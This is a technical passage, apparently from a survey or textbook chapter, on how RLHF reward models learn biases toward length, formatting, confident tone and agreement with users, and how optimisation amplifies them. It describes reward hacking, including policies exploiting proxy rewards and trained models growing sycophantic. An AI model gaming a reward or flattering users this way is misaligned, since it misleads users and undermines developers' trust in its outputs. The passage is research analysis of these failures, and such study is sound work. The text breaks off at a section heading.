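| Number of pairs | Quality of the longer response | Times the longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Better | 81 |
| 10 | Worse | 6 |

A linear reward needs two weights here, w_L for length and w_Q for quality. Code each pair by the difference between the longer response and the shorter one. The difference in length is always +1, and the difference in quality is +1 in the first 90 pairs and −1 in the other ten. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares:

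σ(w_L + w_Q) = 81/90 = 0.9, so w_L + w_Q = log 9 = 2.20

σ(w_L − w_Q) = 6/10 = 0.6, so w_L − w_Q = log 1.5 = 0.41

The solution is w_L = 1.30 and w_Q = 0.90. Length gets a larger weight than quality, even though the raters chose the better response in 85 of the 100 pairs.

Accuracy hardly reveals the fault. This reward always ranks the longer response first, so it agrees with the raters 81 + 6 = 87 times, while a reward based on quality alone agrees with them 81 + 4 = 85 times. A developer who compared the two by accuracy would choose the faulty reward because it scores two points higher.

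The outcome depends almost entirely on the ten unusual pairs. If the longer, worse response had won four of them instead of six, the weights would have swapped, to 0.90 for length and 1.30 for quality. A large data set can therefore contain very little information about how raters trade one feature against another.

### Raters' biases and biases the model adds

In this example, the reward model's predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 match the raters' choices, and the raters chose the longer, worse response more often than not. With only ten labels, that could be chance, but if the pattern held in a larger sample, the bias would come from the raters.

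A reward model can also add a bias that no rater has. Suppose raters care only about quality, and the data contain only the 90 pairs in which the longer response is better. The labels now fix only the sum of the weights, at 2.20, so putting all the weight on length fits as perfectly as putting it all on quality. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and end at 1.10 each.

The split becomes more lopsided if length is more prominent in the hidden state. If the difference in length is twice the difference in quality, each update moves the weight on length twice as far as the weight on quality. The weight on length also multiplies a difference twice as large, so length contributes four-fifths of the 2.20 points. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data leave the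 reward underdetermined at any sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes recent work that makes a similar division, tracing reliance on spurious features to a mean bias in the spurious feature and to its correlation with the features that matter. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart without looking at the data.

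In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the features that preference labels reward without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They embedded both responses in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair. For each feature, a language model read pairs where the feature was strong and described how the two responses differed. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for the difference in word count.

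They applied this to seven public data sets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the short lists of features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. Much of what a reward model learns from these data sets therefore corresponds to differences a person can name, such as formatting or an uncertain tone.

Some of these features reflect what raters wanted. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the examples that Movva and colleagues checked, the chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request, and the user had voted for the unsafe alternative. Raters' preferences also differed between data sets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set on helpfulness and harmlessness.

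Other features could lead a reward model to learn a bias that the raters do not hold. In the Community Alignment data set, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The raters were penalizing irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability itself, even on a prompt about reducing household waste, where it is relevant. They warn of this risk but do not test whether reward models trained on the data make the mistake.

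Movva and colleagues stress that their features only correlate with the labels, but one of their experiments shows that the labels they flagged affect a reward model. They reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, choosing the pairs in which the preference against refusals was most visible, and trained a reward model on the edited data. With the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing gives 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects did not get worse.

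### How training turns a slight preference into a strong one

The next step is to train a policy against the reward. With π_ref for the starting model and β for the strength of the KL penalty (λ in the previous section), the best policy is again

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

For some prompt, the starting model might be equally likely to write a longer, worse response and a shorter, better one. If the earlier reward, with weights of 1.30 for length and 0.90 for quality, scores the longer response 0.41 points (log 1.5) higher, the odds in favour of the longer response after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β.

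| Penalty β | Odds of the longer, worse response | Its share of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split, but at β = 0.1 it almost always writes the worse response, which 60% of raters preferred.

Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. Their accuracy is the same, because accuracy depends only on the rankings.

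Amplification is also the reason RLHF works. A response that is both longer and better scores 2.20 points higher than one that is shorter and worse, and training almost eliminates the shorter, worse response. The wrong weights do harm mainly when the policy cannot improve both length and quality, for instance when it cannot produce the right answer and can more easily make a response longer than make it better.

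Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without any training. The policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the policy is equally likely to write a longer, worse response or a shorter, better one, and the reward model scores the longer one higher, best-of-n returns the shorter one only when all n samples are short. Best-of-6 therefore returns the longer one 63 times in 64. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, because the choice depends only on the ranking.

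Best-of-n is nevertheless milder in an important respect, because it can only return responses that the starting policy can already produce, and it makes none of them more than n times as likely. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses are longer and worse, and the rest are shorter and better. Best-of-16 raises the share of longer, worse responses to 15%, while ideal training at β = 0.1 raises it to 37%. When no two responses have the same score, best-of-n's KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

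Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. After many steps, the policy may write texts that the starting model would almost never have written. Raters have not compared any texts like these, so the preference loss does not constrain their scores. Suppose the longer response in each training pair had about 100 extra words, which makes 100 words worth 1.30 points. If the reward keeps rising at that rate, 500 extra words are worth 6.5 points, seven times as much as being the better response. Raters might well reject such a padded answer, but no pair in the data would show it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how, across many kinds of reward, strong optimisation moves a policy into regions that the training data barely cover, where superficial signs of quality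 dominate the score.

### Accurate rewards that produce failed policies

Causal confusion means relying on features that merely accompany the ones that matter. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied it in three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label 52,326 pairs of recorded movements. They trained a small neural network on these pairs to serve as the reward function, then trained one policy to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

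| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy received a higher total learned reward than the successful one (277 versus 124 for feeding). The failed policies had maximized the learned reward well, so the problem was the reward rather than poor reinforcement learning.

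In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recorded movements, so the signed difference in position, which becomes negative behind the head, predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the person's face towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun at speeds absent from that data.

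Tien and colleagues simulated two kinds of rater error. Rewards learned from the resulting labels were at least as accurate on new pairs as rewards learned from perfect labels, but led to far worse policies. One reward with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Penalizing the policy for leaving the range of the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

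These reward networks had two small layers and no pretraining, so we can infer little about language models from their failure rates. A pretrained base model might make the right feature easier to learn, but it would also offer many more wrong ones. Still, for both kinds of model, accuracy on pairs resembling the training data is poor evidence about the resulting policy.

Causal confusion in the reward differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates goal misgeneralization with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so policies can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

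### Measuring over-optimisation

The standard measurement for language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Checking every stage of training with human raters would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in the raters' place. This "gold" model labeled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

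The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score is

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains shrink. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

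Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain. A KL penalty affected the gold score about as much as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

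The labels always favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so they were consistent and unbiased relative to the target. The decline must therefore come from the proxies' errors in generalizing from a limited number of pairs.

Random error alone would not produce a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average true reward is

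s · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution from the one assumed or something other than noise is involved. A spurious feature that comes at the expense of quality, as in the example with length, would be enough to make the true reward fall.

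Later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as Direct Preference Optimization. It was still unclear how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the average gain in true reward is at most

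σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy has no information about the others. The best it can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the labels contain no more information for the policy to use.

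Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. If the formula is right, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

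The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they again used a reward model in place of human raters. The theory also treats each response's reward as independent of the others. Under that assumption, responses share no features, so a reward model cannot learn a spurious one. The theory explains why scarce labels limit the gain, but not why the true reward falls.

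### Which features training amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for predicting whether training will make a particular behaviour more common. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief.

For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. The other responses correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the corrections. The best policy's share of agreeing responses is then

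p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. The same reasoning applies to any property that a response either has or lacks.

When the penalty β is large enough that training changes the model only slightly, the condition for agreement to increase reduces to agreeing responses scoring higher on average than corrections. Under stronger training, the highest scores matter more and can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 3 one time in ten. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 10 raises the share of agreeing responses to 52%. With β = 0.5, the few corrections that score 3 become much more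 likely, and the share falls to 15%. If the scores were swapped, a few high-scoring flattering responses could make agreement more common even though corrections score higher on average. Best-of-n behaves similarly, except that each response's weight depends on its rank among the starting model's responses.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in scores back to the raters. Only pairs with one agreeing response and one correction can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the gap in average scores equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, log(P/(1 − P)). Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without creating a gap in its favor, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. This part of the theory assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them,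 so it covers raters' biases but not those that a reward model adds by generalizing from too few pairs.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the condition holds, using prompts from a sycophancy benchmark in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for reward models of 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

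They also checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on responses from a different model. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. An existing RLHF-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

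The prediction about direction is better supported than the figure of 30% to 40%. The instructions that produced the two sets of responses probably changed their style as well, so a reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of the prompt templates they list, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their sample prompts is about the model's favourite colour, so agreeing with the user is not a mistake in either case. Even if the figure is accurate, the reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts.

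### The same problem with hand-chosen features

A designer's list of named features limits which features can get credit for the reward, but it does not stop the listed features from sharing that credit. If an expert driver goes fast only in the left lane, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm cannot distinguish a reward for speed from a reward for being in that lane. But the car's colour cannot receive weight of its own unless it is on the list, even if it predicts the expert's behaviour well. When a reward model starts from a language model instead, any property that the hidden state encodes can get credit.

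Tien and colleagues' experiments show both sides of this trade-off. In the reaching task, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they removed, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its error involved the spoon's position, which any sensible list of inputs would include.

When the reward network could not observe the food, which was relevant to the task, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network put too much weight on the spoon's position, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing input had damaged only the reward learning. The same kind of error occurred in the example of the driver who avoided pedestrians, where a missing feature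 made the verge seem attractive.

For the scratching task, neither a larger data set nor a larger network produced a reward that worked, but adding one well-chosen feature greatly improved the policy. The feature indicated whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch, which the network could in principle have computed from its existing inputs.

Named features also let people explain their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of someone gathering mushrooms, whose reward depends on colour, shape and weight. People say which mushroom they prefer overall and which they prefer on a single feature. If they describe a choice in terms of colour and shape, the method treats weight as probably irrelevant to them. Raters could not say which option they prefer on an unnamed direction in a hidden state.

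The example with 100 pairs had named features too, and the fit still gave length more weight (1.30) than quality (0.90). But anyone who read those two weights would have noticed the fault, which a two-point difference in accuracy hid. In a reward model for text, the same preference for length would be spread over thousands of weights, so a developer would have to test for it.

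## Length and formatting

Length bias in a reward model is the difference in score that length causes when the correctness and content of a response stay the same. Testing for it therefore requires changing only the response's length. If padding a correct solution raises its score by two points, the length bias is two points. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a robust reward model should not respond to the length of a mathematical solution when its quality is unchanged. Scores may still correlate with length overall, because longer answers often say more.

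### Why correlation overstates the bias

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between length and score, but it can be positive even when a reward model has no such bias. Suppose a model gives one point to every correct answer and none to the others, regardless of length. If 70 of 100 long answers are correct but only 40 of 100 short ones, the correlation is 0.30.

Differences between prompts can also raise the correlation between length and reward, since some questions that call for longer answers tend to get higher scores. Fein and colleagues measured this with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. When they pooled all the responses, the correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute value across five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, it averaged only 0.10. The correlation within prompts matters more for training,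 because a policy can change its responses but not the prompts it receives.

### Rewarding length alone

Researchers had long noticed that RLHF makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length. They trained reward models and policies from Meta's Llama-7B on three data sets. WebGPT has human-labeled long answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD has automatically labeled dialogues. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens during reinforcement learning.

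The researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses. The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty. The method also attributes to length any gain from useful information that the longer answers added.

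In another experiment, they replaced the learned reward with a formula that measured nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the model before RLHF, according to language models that simulated human raters.

| Data set | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight responses, no training |
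|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The simulated raters may have favoured long answers themselves, but this cannot explain all of the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive filler, so that the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment therefore shows that the policies gained little from the learned reward models that they could not have gained from a token count, but it doesn't show that the raters cared only about length.

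The labels favoured longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would have matched 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of the labels, about six percentage points more than always choosing the longer response. On most training pairs, the reward models gave the two responses nearly equal scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer response mostly scored higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

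### Recent models can penalise padding

Fein and colleagues tested whether this still holds for newer reward models. Three of their five models, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training method but have different base models. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. These four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model designed for classifying text rather than writing it.

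The test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one incorrect and one correct solution from each set of attempts. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. The researchers then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping the answer. The padded solutions averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

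| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct one when that one was padded. The four recent models have the opposite bias. They chose the incorrect solution in 15% to 25% of pairs when the correct one was concise, and padding the correct one raised this to between 29% and 44%.

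Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for length. Some penalty for length may be justified, because few people want a 477-word answer to a school problem and a small model may introduce mistakes when it pads a solution. But the padded solutions were compared with wrong answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points of accuracy. Such heavy padding is unusual. Among 64 ordinary responses to the same mathematics question, the correlation between length and reward was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the recent models, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa.

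On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, however, the raw correlation was positive for all four recent models, between 0.27 and 0.47. A developer who relied on this correlation might add a length penalty to models that already penalise padding. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during training, the policy's answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions.

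### Lists, bold text and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a program can delete bold markers without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of responses for each kind of formatting by removing it from responses that contained it. Reward models and other automatic judges then compared the two versions in each pair. The table shows how often the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win.

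| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked to compare responses | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. That standard is too strict for lists and bold text, which can make an answer easier to read. The emoji results are harder to defend. One model almost always preferred emoji and another usually rejected them, so at least one must be far from what most readers want.

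The researchers then measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example with the relevant formatting from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. This model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two responses differed only in the list, with the list always preferred. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the model chose lists 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% the figure rose to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The original collection had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs and 0.7% at most about 500.

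So few pairs were enough partly because no other pairs in the data provided evidence about lists. As in the earlier example with 100 pairs, the few comparisons that isolate a feature largely determine its weight. The added pairs were also unusually clear, since the list was the only possible reason for the label. In real data sets, formatting differences are mixed with other differences, so a hundred ordinary pairs with lists would probably have less effect.

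Training policies against these reward models made the policies use more formatting. An instruction-tuned Llama model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training, even when the reward model had seen no formatted examples. The increase was largest when the reward model repeatedly scored new responses from the current policy during training. With this approach, 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as 60,000 did when all the responses came from the starting model, and further rounds increased it again.

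### What people prefer when only the style changes

Reward models may still be right about what people like. On LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena, the responses that voters preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Zhang and colleagues also found that these voters favoured bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. But votes on ordinary responses, like raw correlations, don't isolate the effect of length, because the longer response may also be better in other ways.

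Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had people and reward models judge the same controlled pairs of responses. For each original response, GPT-4o wrote a version with more of a feature, such as technical jargon, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so both versions had traces of GPT-4o's editing. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was used as the human judgment. The four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, were all trained on the 2024 Skywork preference data.

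| Feature | Reward models preferred the version with more of it | People preferred the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

People usually rejected extra length that added nothing, even though Arena voters tended to choose longer responses. The two findings are compatible if the longer Arena responses often said more. For structure, however, people shared the reward models' strong preference, so it does not look like a bias. People and the reward models disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that differed in structure.

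The reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. If they had chosen at random, picking the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 49%. Their choices therefore did not usefully predict when people would accept jargon.

The models' tolerance of jargon may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon is a spurious feature because it can accompany quality in ordinary data even though people dislike it when nothing else changes. For example, a technical answer to a technical question may well be the better one.

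These are small samples, so a human figure could be off by up to ten percentage points. The vagueness pairs concerned research on language processing, and Bharadwaj and colleagues judged them themselves. Their results for length are also the opposite of those of Fein and colleagues, who found that recent Skywork models penalised padding. The later models had newer training data, but the tests differed too. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a long and a short version of the same answer, while Fein and colleagues compared a long correct answer with a short wrong one. It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the models and how much from the tests.

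### Larger base models and more data

If reward models rely on length because they cannot recognise quality well enough, larger base models and more labels should help. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM*. They took about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They used these pairs to train reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

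With more data, the models became steadily better at rejecting well-written responses that contained factual errors or missed the question, and the largest model also improved steadily on mathematics, code and factual knowledge. More data did not clearly improve scores on tests of agreement with subjective judgments at any model size.

Wang and colleagues found that as the models and the amount of data grew, the models' choices tended to correlate less with which response was longer and which had more formatting. The improvement came from pairs in which voters had preferred the shorter answer. Early in training, a model was right on 57% of these pairs, compared with 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won. Its accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, while its accuracy on the others stayed roughly stable.

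Even the largest model's choices correlated with style more strongly than the voters' choices did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models still relied on style too much. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model's choices can follow length more closely than the votes do even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose voters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and nothing else predicts their choice. An accurate model would then pick the longer answer every time, so its choices would match length perfectly even though the votes follow it only weakly. The correlation's decline with scale is better evidence about the models' reliance on style than the remaining gap is, although more data cannot remove a preference for length that the voters themselves have.

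### Leaderboards and style control

A reward model that relies less on style can look worse on a test whose labels reward style. Wang and colleagues dealt with this using style control, a method from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The Arena uses it to estimate how chatbots would rank if their responses had the same style. When the method is applied to a reward model, it predicts each label from two differences between responses A and B:

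log-odds that A is preferred = α × (difference in score) + β · (difference in style)

The four measures of style are length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The weights α and β are chosen to best fit the labels, so the style term accounts for preferences that would otherwise count for or against the reward model.

Controlling for style barely changed the results on data from trained annotators who had followed detailed guidelines. It made a large difference on labels from Arena voters and GPT-4, and the difference grew as the reward models became larger and were trained on more data. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better on the Arena labels than the 7-billion-parameter one, an advantage that had not been visible without it. Still, further training did not improve either model's results on these tests, so style was only part of the explanation.

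The choice of benchmark can affect when a developer stops training. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses, and the chosen responses became shorter as training continued. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which response is better, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

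Adjusting for formatting can also change which chatbot appears best. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight chatbots with an ordinary reward model and again with one they had trained not to reward bold text or lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, while Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth.

Style control has the opposite weakness to raw correlation. If longer answers win because they say more, the adjustment can attribute that advantage to length and remove it. It can also remove real preferences, such as the preference for structured answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found when the content stayed the same.

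## Confident tone and agreement with the user

A developer who wants a reward model to ignore length can count words without knowing whether any answer is right. Confidence and agreement with the user are harder because both are sometimes good. A confident answer serves a patient better than a hedged one if it is correct, but worse if it is wrong. A response should likewise agree with users when they are right and correct them when they are mistaken. The reward for either feature therefore has to depend on whether the answer or the user is right, which raters often cannot check.

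### The order an ideal reward model would give

For a question that a reward model is able to judge, Fein and colleagues propose this order, from highest score to lowest:

correct and plain ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect and plain

Hedging should lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for an incorrect one. No weighted sum of truth and confidence can do this. Let t be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let c be 1 for a plain answer and −1 for a hedged one. The table compares a reward that adds the two features with one that multiplies them.

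| Answer | t | c | 2t + c | 2t + t·c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct, hedged | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incorrect, hedged | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Incorrect, plain | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The sum puts the last two answers in the wrong order, as would any positive weight on c. If c had twice the weight of t, a wrong answer stated without hedging would score higher than a hedged correct one. The product t·c, which statisticians call an interaction, gives the right order. A linear reward head cannot multiply two entries of the hidden state, so the earlier layers have to compute the product, which they can do only if they have also computed whether the answer is true.

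Agreement with the user works the same way. The agreeing response is correct only when the user's claim is true, so a reward for agreement itself favors the correct response only as often as users are right.

Raters who cannot check whether an answer is true can end up judging it by its tone. Favouring the confident answer may be sensible, since people tend to speak more confidently about subjects they know. But a policy trained on those choices can learn to sound confident without becoming more accurate.

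### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much tone affects human judgment. They gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

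The crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because they took an uncertain tone as a sign of error. When the researchers checked the answers themselves, they found fewer errors in the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

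The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, because good answers may sound more assertive. In a separate experiment without the tone instructions, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did, so a single rating can be a poor measure of whether an answer is true.

Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to RLHF, but the comparison does show that an answer can get a high rating while sounding less assertive.

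### Reward models prefer stated confidence

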